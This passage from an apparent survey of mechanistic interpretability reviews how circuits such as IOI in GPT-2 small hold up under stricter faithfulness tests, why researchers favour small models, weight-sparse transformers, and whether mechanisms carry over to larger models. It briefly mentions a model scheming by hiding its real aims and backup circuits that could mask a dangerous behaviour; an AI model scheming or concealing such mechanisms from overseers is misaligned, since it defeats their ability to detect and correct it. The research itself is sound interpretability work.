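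The complaint that the field concentrates on small models was accurate for most research on open models up to 2024, and still seems accurate for much of the work on circuits. Casper's claim that researchers avoid useful problems is too strong, although useful applications seem to be a minority of the work.

### Why researchers use small models

The most obvious reason is lack of access. Nearly every method described so far requires a model's weights or activations, but companies that sell access to closed models normally provide only the outputs. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers often justify interpretability by the danger of powerful models whose internals they are not allowed to examine.

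Large open models take a lot of hardware to run. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small needs about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory and fits on any laptop. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a well-equipped laboratory can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but beyond this the work gets much harder. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least 14 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each, and researchers must also adapt their experiments to a model spread across several machines.

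Finding a circuit multiplies the computation required, because the model must be run many times. Patching every attention head in GPT-2 small once takes 144 runs. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, and each run requires roughly 3,500 times as much computation, so the same search takes about 400,000 times as much. Researchers can avoid most of this computation with *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the importance of every connection at once. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how small changes inside a model would affect its output. But Barez and colleagues warn that these estimates may miss interactions between components, and that circuit discovery can still be impractical for frontier models.

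Training an SAE takes computing time, and researchers often also pay for a commercial model to describe its features and test the descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) identifies these expenses as a barrier, particularly for universities. A student with one graphics card and a few months can do a thorough study of GPT-2 small, but not of a model a thousand times larger.

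Software has made GPT-2 even more attractive. TransformerLens, a library originally developed by Neel Nanda, lets researchers record, change or remove a model's activations with a few lines of code. Sawant and Krejčí note that it works with models such as the GPT-2 family and reduces the need for large computing systems. It also works with larger models, and the replication in the table used it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But GPT-2 small also has published circuits, which researchers can use to check the results of a new method. Each new paper that does this gives other researchers another reason to use the same model.

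Some questions can only be answered on certain open models, most of them fairly small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* required data on how often words occurred in the training text, which is available for the Pythia models. Other studies need several copies of a model trained from different random starting points, or versions saved throughout training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) concedes that these don't exist for most models and directs researchers to Pythia and another open family, OLMo 2. Pressure to publish may also favor small models, since they give results sooner.

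### What has changed

Several of these obstacles are now smaller. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large open models loaded on its own machines, so researchers don't have to wait for them to load. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to NDIF, which runs it alongside other people's and returns the results. In the team's tests, activation patching itself also ran faster through NDIF than on a separate computing node for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The team also ran a pilot programme with Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF can't provide access to the internals of closed models, but the team argues that companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing their weights.

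Researchers can also download dictionaries instead of training them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides dictionaries for the company's open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Companies had already trained dictionaries on their own closed models, but outsiders could not use them. With Gemma Scope 2, a university group can study features in a model more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 small without paying to train the dictionaries, which is the most expensive step.

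Anyone with enough hardware can inspect the largest open models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but the usual methods don't work as well on them. Many of these models use a *mixture of experts*, which replaces the single MLP in an ordinary transformer layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation in one layer can change which experts the model selects in later layers. A researcher then can't easily tell whether the answer changed because of the information in the activation or because different experts processed it. Some of these models have 256 or more experts in a layer, so there are also many more possible paths to search.

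Researchers do not necessarily choose more realistic tasks when they study larger open models. To measure NDIF's speed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on open models with up to 66 billion parameters, using 32 sentences from the IOI dataset as inputs.

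## Do the published circuits survive harder tests?

Researchers use the IOI circuit to check new methods, so mistakes in it can spread to work on other tasks. Wang and colleagues already knew it was incomplete. Since 2024, other researchers have tested it and several similar circuits under conditions the discoverers did not choose, and most have done worse than their original scores suggested.

### Three tests for six circuits

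Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three properties of an ideal circuit and devised a statistical test for each:

1. The circuit *preserves* the behaviour. If it is a good copy of the model, each of the two should do better than the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues accepted anything from 40% to 60%.
2. The circuit *localises* the behaviour. Once the researchers knock it out, the performance of the rest of the model on an input should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance on it.
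3. The circuit is *minimal*. Removing any of its connections should nearly always matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers knew the correct circuit in advance. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. The other four circuits came from trained transformers: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a "docstring" circuit that fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

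| Circuit | Type of model | Preserves | Localises | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Compiled from a program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | Toy transformer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Toy transformer | No | No | Yes |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | No | No | No |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | No | No | No |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only real language model in the group, failed every test. But the tests are very strict. A circuit fails the first test if it always falls short of the model, even slightly, and fails the third if it has a single unnecessary connection.

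Measures of degree are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without making either less faithful. Wang and colleagues had checked that every head in the IOI circuit mattered, but a head can matter even if some of its connections don't. Both circuits were also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Researchers had clearly found real mechanisms, but had not identified very accurately which connections belonged to them.

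When the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, knocking out just the circuit oddly did more damage to the IOI and greater-than tasks than knocking out the whole model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. A circuit's apparent importance therefore depended partly on how they removed it.

### One circuit, many scores

A researcher measuring faithfulness must decide whether to knock out whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to do this at every token or only at some. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same procedure.

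The choice of replacement can greatly affect a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference on a sentence is 4, and a head outside the circuit gives the same output on every sentence of this type. That output signals that a name should come next, and the name-mover heads depend on it. If researchers replace the output with its average, the signal is preserved, and the circuit might reach a logit difference of 3.6 and score 90%. If they set the output to zero, the signal disappears, and the logit difference might fall to 1, giving the same circuit a score of 25%.

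These numbers are invented, but Miller and colleagues found even larger differences when they retested the IOI circuit. Its published score was 87%. Knocking out connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, while knocking out heads at every token lowered it. Some combinations of these choices could push the score above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the model did, and others could push it below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

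A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

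In this example, the circuit scores 100% without matching the model on either sentence, because its errors go in opposite directions and cancel in the average. Errors also offset each other in the real circuit's average. Its faithfulness varied widely from one sentence to the next, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the model rates the two names almost equally likely, because calculating the score then means dividing by a number close to zero.

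Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Researchers should set activations to zero if they want the circuit to include whatever decides that a name comes next, and replace them with averages if they take that decision for granted. Their example is the Tracr model that counts the letter x, where one connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection is therefore essential under zero ablation but irrelevant when the replacement comes from another input. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the correct circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation in the methods and in the definition of the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

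So two different scores can both be right because they measure different things. A score of "87% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report exactly what they removed and how.

### Sentences that break the explanation

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when the correct name is also repeated, but they did not check what the circuit does on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and in a longer version also "Mary sat on a bench". A circuit that works by crossing out repeated names should fail on these sentences, because both names are repeated and none would be left.

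| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Instead, the circuit did better than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the IOI circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the heads that detect repetition, and the test knocks out the paths from all the other words. The circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so it always suppresses "John", which happens to be correct. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John", which makes the model less confident. The standard IOI sentences can't show this effect because John is the only person they mention twice.

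When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found all the same heads as before, plus some extra connections. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. The team concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems right about the heads, but the three-step algorithm, which was the part of the explanation that people could understand, did not generalise.

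uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They took 1,000 inputs for each task, paired each with 1,000 altered inputs that supplied the replacement activations, and compared the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

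| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 |

The IOI circuit often did worst when the sentence was about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit may also do badly on others that weren't tested.

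This test is also harsher than the original, because the altered sentence could have a different object and place, whereas Wang and colleagues changed only the names. Their explanation also covered only the choice between two names. Still, a kiss is an ordinary thing to give, and an average over all the sentences would not have revealed the problem.

The greater-than circuit held up best. Even on its ten worst inputs, its most likely answer matched the model's. Yet this circuit had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests and had twice as many connections as it needed. A circuit can evidently reproduce the behaviour reliably even when many of its connections are unnecessary.

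### Why one behaviour can have several circuits

One reason is that models have backup components, like the backup heads in the IOI circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of backup behaviour. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might be the cause in their model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites work by Dutta and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, which has several parallel pathways that write the answer during step-by-step reasoning. A component in such a model can look unimportant when removed, even if it contributed a lot to the answer.

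Another reason is that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Nanda and colleagues' addition network learned the "clock" algorithm, which adds angles on a circle, every time they trained it. But Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas showed in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that a modest change to the network can produce something else. They fixed the attention so that it gave both numbers equal weight, and the network learned to use the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

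½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint lies at half the answer's angle, or exactly opposite. With 3 + 5 modulo 7, for example, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling this and subtracting a full turn gives 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 25.7 degrees, on the same line through the centre, and doubling that angle also gives 51.4. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

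The two algorithms score a candidate answer *c* slightly differently:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. The network makes up for this by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. Both networks add correctly, so their answers alone would not distinguish the algorithms, but researchers can tell them apart by checking whether the logits depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several such algorithms in parallel. Whether these count as different algorithms depends partly on how they are described, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later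 argued that they are versions of a single, more abstract one.

These were different networks, but even a single network might have more than one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A".

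The team found 85 circuits inside this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons so that changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons.

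Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the problem, but the improvement levelled off at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues point out that language models are very different from these networks and might not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes language models avoid it should show why.

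### How stable are automatic searches?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but researchers now usually use software, which lets them repeat a search many times. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 random resamples of the same data and searched for a circuit with each, on up to three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means sharing about 72.

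They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Rewording the prompts gave almost exactly 0.8, but changing the search settings could reduce the overlap to less than 0.1. Part of the variation is in the model itself. In GPT-2 small, a connection's measured effect typically varied from one input to the next by about half its average size, even when the team calculated it exactly. The fast approximations that most searches use were much noisier.

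Méloux and colleagues note in their study of stability that unstable results don't prove there are several correct circuits, because better methods or more data might reduce the noise. Some of the circuits were also bad. Those found for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so it is not surprising that they differed from each other.

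The results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are more reassuring. The researchers had five Pythia models copy sequences of random words, and varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they extracted looked different for common and rare words, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers ran them on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

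They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits overstates their accuracy. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, many researchers leave all of that head's outgoing connections working during the test. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible explanations. The study combined settings from published software in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and 44% mainly in the late ones. The circuits also did not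 get the same sentences wrong, which suggests they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

The disagreement is smaller than these figures suggest. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Circuits of such different sizes can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the larger one contains the smaller. The smallest circuits also got only about half the sentences right, so they hardly count as explanations. It is fairer to compare only circuits of the same size, and to check only whether they point to the early, middle or late layers. By this measure, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale planned the analysis in advance and reported these weaknesses.

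The two studies' findings are compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one search method and chose settings that produced faithful circuits, while Mahale included every setting an analyst might defend. Careful researchers who use the same method may well find the same mechanism, but someone given a single circuit diagram cannot tell whether a different analyst would have drawn the same one.

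### What a flawed circuit is good for

An explanation doesn't have to be complete or unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view in their XOR paper, noting that researchers could judge explanations by whether they help predict or control a model. The IOI circuit does quite well by that standard. Researchers used it to predict correctly that an extra "Mary" would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, and the same heads also mattered on sentences the circuit's discoverers never used.

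This defence is stronger for some purposes than for others. Finding one place where an intervention works may be enough to change a model's behaviour, but researchers who want to remove a behaviour or show that it is absent need to know about every mechanism that can produce it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are harmless, but if a model had a backup for a dangerous behaviour, knocking out the main circuit would give false reassurance.

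Researchers also benefit from studying models in which such mistakes are easy to find. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in their XOR network, Shi and colleagues had Tracr models with known answers, and Mahale could run thousands of searches on GPT-2 small. The *Many Circuits* experiments took about 736 GPU hours, though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers who began with a frontier model might have published a circuit with the same faults and never discovered them.

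Small models are therefore good for exposing redundancy, misleading scores and rival explanations. They are much less useful for measuring how often a circuit fails in the wide range of situations a large model encounters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that about 31,000 random samples are enough to put a reliable upper limit on how far a circuit diverges from its model on 99.9% of inputs. Testing that many is practical for IOI, where every input follows a template and there are only eight objects to give. But the limit doesn't cover the remaining 0.1% of inputs, and a mechanism active on a much smaller share than that would most likely not appear in the sample.

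## Why study small models, and do their mechanisms carry over?

Defenders of small models argue that known answers and exhaustive tests are as useful for checking new methods as for exposing bad circuits. They also value small models because other researchers can easily repeat the experiments.

Small models are also useful for testing new methods. Most methods don't work well at first, and a day on one graphics card is easier to justify than weeks on a cluster. If a method can't recover a known mechanism from a four-layer transformer, there is little point in trying it on a frontier model. However, a method that works on a toy model can still fail on all others.

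An explanation of a toy model may be more trustworthy than an explanation of a real model on one narrow task. GPT-2 small probably has many mechanisms that share components with the IOI circuit but are inactive on IOI sentences, so an explanation that fits those sentences could be misleading about what the same heads do on ordinary text. A network trained only on addition has no other tasks for an explanation to miss, but it is much less clear what we can learn about GPT-2 from it.

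Researchers usually compare small models to fruit flies. Biologists study flies because they are small, cheap and quick to breed, and some of what they learned, such as the fact that chromosomes carry genes, is also true of humans. They call such species model organisms, and AI researchers have borrowed the term. But biologists have a reason to expect similarities between flies and humans, which inherited much of their machinery from a common ancestor. Two language models have no common ancestor, though they may share an architecture and much of their training text, so researchers have to check whether their mechanisms are alike.

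### A ladder of interpretable models

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of understanding neural networks completely. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons for pursuing it even though less ambitious research produces useful results sooner. One is that observing a model's behaviour is often not enough to tell which of several explanations is right, for example when the model may be scheming (hiding its real aims). Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals only a little, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. The other is that future AI systems will probably be very different from present ones, and people who know why a safety technique works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

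Gao sees small models as a first step toward interpretable larger ones. He thinks researchers could produce an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, and that studying it would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. So a method that will never work on a frontier model can still be worth developing. Gao also thinks the field has plenty of room to measure its progress, because every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

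One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible because models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. The reader had once hoped that people could at least get fairly robust answers, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads, both of which appear in GPT-2 small. Another reader wanted to start smaller and fully understand one-layer models before anyone moved on to two layers.

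### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI has tried to build simpler models as a step toward understanding more complex ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron in these *weight-sparse* models has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), compared with thousands in an ordinary *dense* transformer. The researchers hope that a model with so few connections can't spread one concept over many neurons.

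The models otherwise resemble GPT-2, and the team trained them on Python code that other OpenAI models had written. After each training step, the software kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight at zero could return if a later update made it large enough. Training began with all the weights, and the number kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of the run. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The team also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

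They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For example, a model had to:

- close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it
- close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was inside another list
- follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable held a set, or with "+=" if it held a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into small pieces, such as single neurons and channels within an attention head, and gave each piece an on-off switch. They then trained the switches to keep both the error and the number of active pieces low. They fixed each switched-off piece at its average value over the training data. They set a target loss of 0.15, which is what a model gets if it gives the correct token a probability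 of about 86%. The remaining pieces formed the circuit, and they measured its size by counting the nonzero weights connecting those pieces.

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit sharply reduced performance, so the rest of the model could not replace it.

This test was also harder than the one used on the IOI circuit, because an average over all kinds of code preserves much less information about the task than an average over similar sentences. Gao says the sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas each head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward because the team made new models instead of explaining an existing one.

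### Two circuits in sparse models

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 pieces and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model writes.

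The bracket circuit is more interesting because it led to a prediction. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and the model uses this average as its measure of the list's depth. A second head checks whether the depth is above a threshold. If it is, the model closes two brackets instead of one.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result depends on the length of the text. As an invented example, suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket scores 0.1 and a nested list with two scores 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list scores only 0.05, and the model closes it as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found that their model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it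 close a flat list with two brackets by adding an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is probably the study's best evidence that sparse models can reveal something about ordinary ones, since the researchers found the weakness by reading a sparse circuit and then saw it in the dense models. But it doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, because other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

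The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. They are less sure about the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Even in the bracket circuit, they left out some smaller components that have more than 1,200 connections with the rest of the model.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. In their experiments, making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its ability and interpretability. But they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

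Their alternative is to train a sparse model whose activations can be converted to and from those of an existing dense model. A *bridge* before every attention block and every MLP converts the activations in both directions. Training rewards accurate conversions. It also uses hybrid runs, in which one model runs the first few layers, a bridge converts the activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. These runs are trained to match the dense model's own output.

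To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the entry in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, converted this change with a bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. Like other steering experiments, they don't show which steps the dense model normally uses.

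The circuits may not describe even the sparse models correctly. Jacob Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the models compute. More favourably, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the nonzero weights one at a time. This was not true of dense models, including a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, so a bridge is needed to make ordinary models readable in this way.

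The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more basic problem in a comment on Gao's post announcing the paper. He asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could either make a series of sparse model organisms up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in frontier models, or build a bridge to a frontier model that covers only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They also admit that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would be a problem for the whole approach of working up from small models to large ones.

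### What could carry over

People can mean several things when they say that research on small models scales. A *method* carries over if researchers can use it to learn something about a larger model. A *component* carries over if the larger model has it too. A *whole explanation* carries over if the larger model performs the task with the same kinds of components, connected in the same way. A method can work well on a large model but still reveal a mechanism that no small model has.

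Induction heads were the first major test of whether components found in small language models carry over to larger ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to test whether these heads explain most of *in-context learning*. They defined this as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on, and measured it as the model's loss on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th.

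Every model with more than one layer went through a sudden change early in training, when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. A normal one-layer model showed no such change. It can't form induction heads, because they need a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, a one-layer model went through the change too.

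Knocking out the induction heads reduced in-context learning in small models, but the researchers didn't have complete knockout results for larger ones. They argued that all their measurements looked alike in small and large models, and that a change in mechanism would probably have shown up in those measurements. This is reasonable, but they also acknowledged that larger models have more heads, and that other combinations of heads might form at the same time as induction heads and produce much of the in-context learning.

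Two later studies suggest they were right to consider this. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers knocked out all the induction heads in three models while the models learned artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to learn part of the pattern. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the two types were distinct, though correlated.

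Heads that behave alike can also work differently. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Their own models couldn't do this because those models stored no positions in the residual stream. Both kinds of head continue a repeated phrase, so a purely behavioural test wouldn't distinguish them.

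### When two mechanisms are the same

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott tried to make such comparisons more precise in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott points out that researchers usually want to learn about language models in general but have no representative sample of them. Cognitive science has a similar problem because it has relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

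Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another. Only the first is necessary for calling them the same, but each of the others strengthens the case. Trott tests two of the five on *1-back heads*, which attend to the previous token.

| Type of correspondence | The components in both models… | Result for 1-back heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Not tested |
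| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Very consistent |
| Positional | occupy similar layers | Less consistent |
| Relational | interact with other components in similar ways | Not tested |
| Configurational | correspond to similar regions or structures in the weights | Not tested |

The experiment used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size. Trott ran saved versions of each model on ten English stories and measured the share of attention each head gave to the previous token. A head's score was its average share, so a head with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 at three successive tokens would score 0.8.

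Strong 1-back heads usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Models of the same size followed almost the same course whatever their starting point, with an average correlation of 0.99. Between models of different sizes, the average was 0.95. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads' scores rose faster and peaked higher. The heads' location was less predictable. Even among the smallest models, the main 1-back head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

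Trott calls this something like a lower bound, because if such a simple component didn't recur in such similar models, there would be little hope that anything else would. The component did recur, at least in its timing. But the experiment measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions. A researcher who finds a 1-back head in one Pythia model can expect to find one in another, but will have to search for it again.

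### Does the IOI explanation carry over?

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using versions saved throughout training. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, matching a pronoun to a name, and matching a verb to its subject.

Individual heads were unstable. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to do the task. A diagram listing the original heads would have been out of date before a fifth of training was complete.

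To see whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the finished 160-million-parameter model, then checked its three main steps in other versions of the model and in models of other sizes. For each step, they knocked out the heads expected to perform it and compared the effect with knocking out everything that could have contributed at that point. A score of 100% would mean the expected heads accounted for the whole effect. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which heads copy the right name or suppress the wrong one. They stayed fairly steady during training and were also high in the larger models.

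The overall algorithm that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small therefore recurs in a different family of models and at more than 20 times the size, but the details vary. The 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate-token heads, though the larger ones do. Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help, because they mainly lower the logit of the repeated name. The number of components in a circuit also tended to rise with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

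This is the strongest evidence that explanations from small models can carry over, but it has limits. With a score a little above 50%, other components could still contribute a lot, and these measurements don't show what those components do. All the Pythia models share a design and a training dataset, so they are probably more alike than models from different companies. The researchers also chose tasks that even small models can learn. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show a different pattern.

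### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

A year earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tried the existing methods on Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). They gave it MMLU questions in six subjects it was good at and studied how it matched its selected answer to the corresponding letter, not how it selected the answer.

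They first calculated how much each head and MLP contributed directly to the correct letter's logit, minus its average contribution to all four letters. If a head adds 2.0 to B and 0.4 to each of A, C and D, its average contribution is 0.8, and its net contribution to B is 1.2. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

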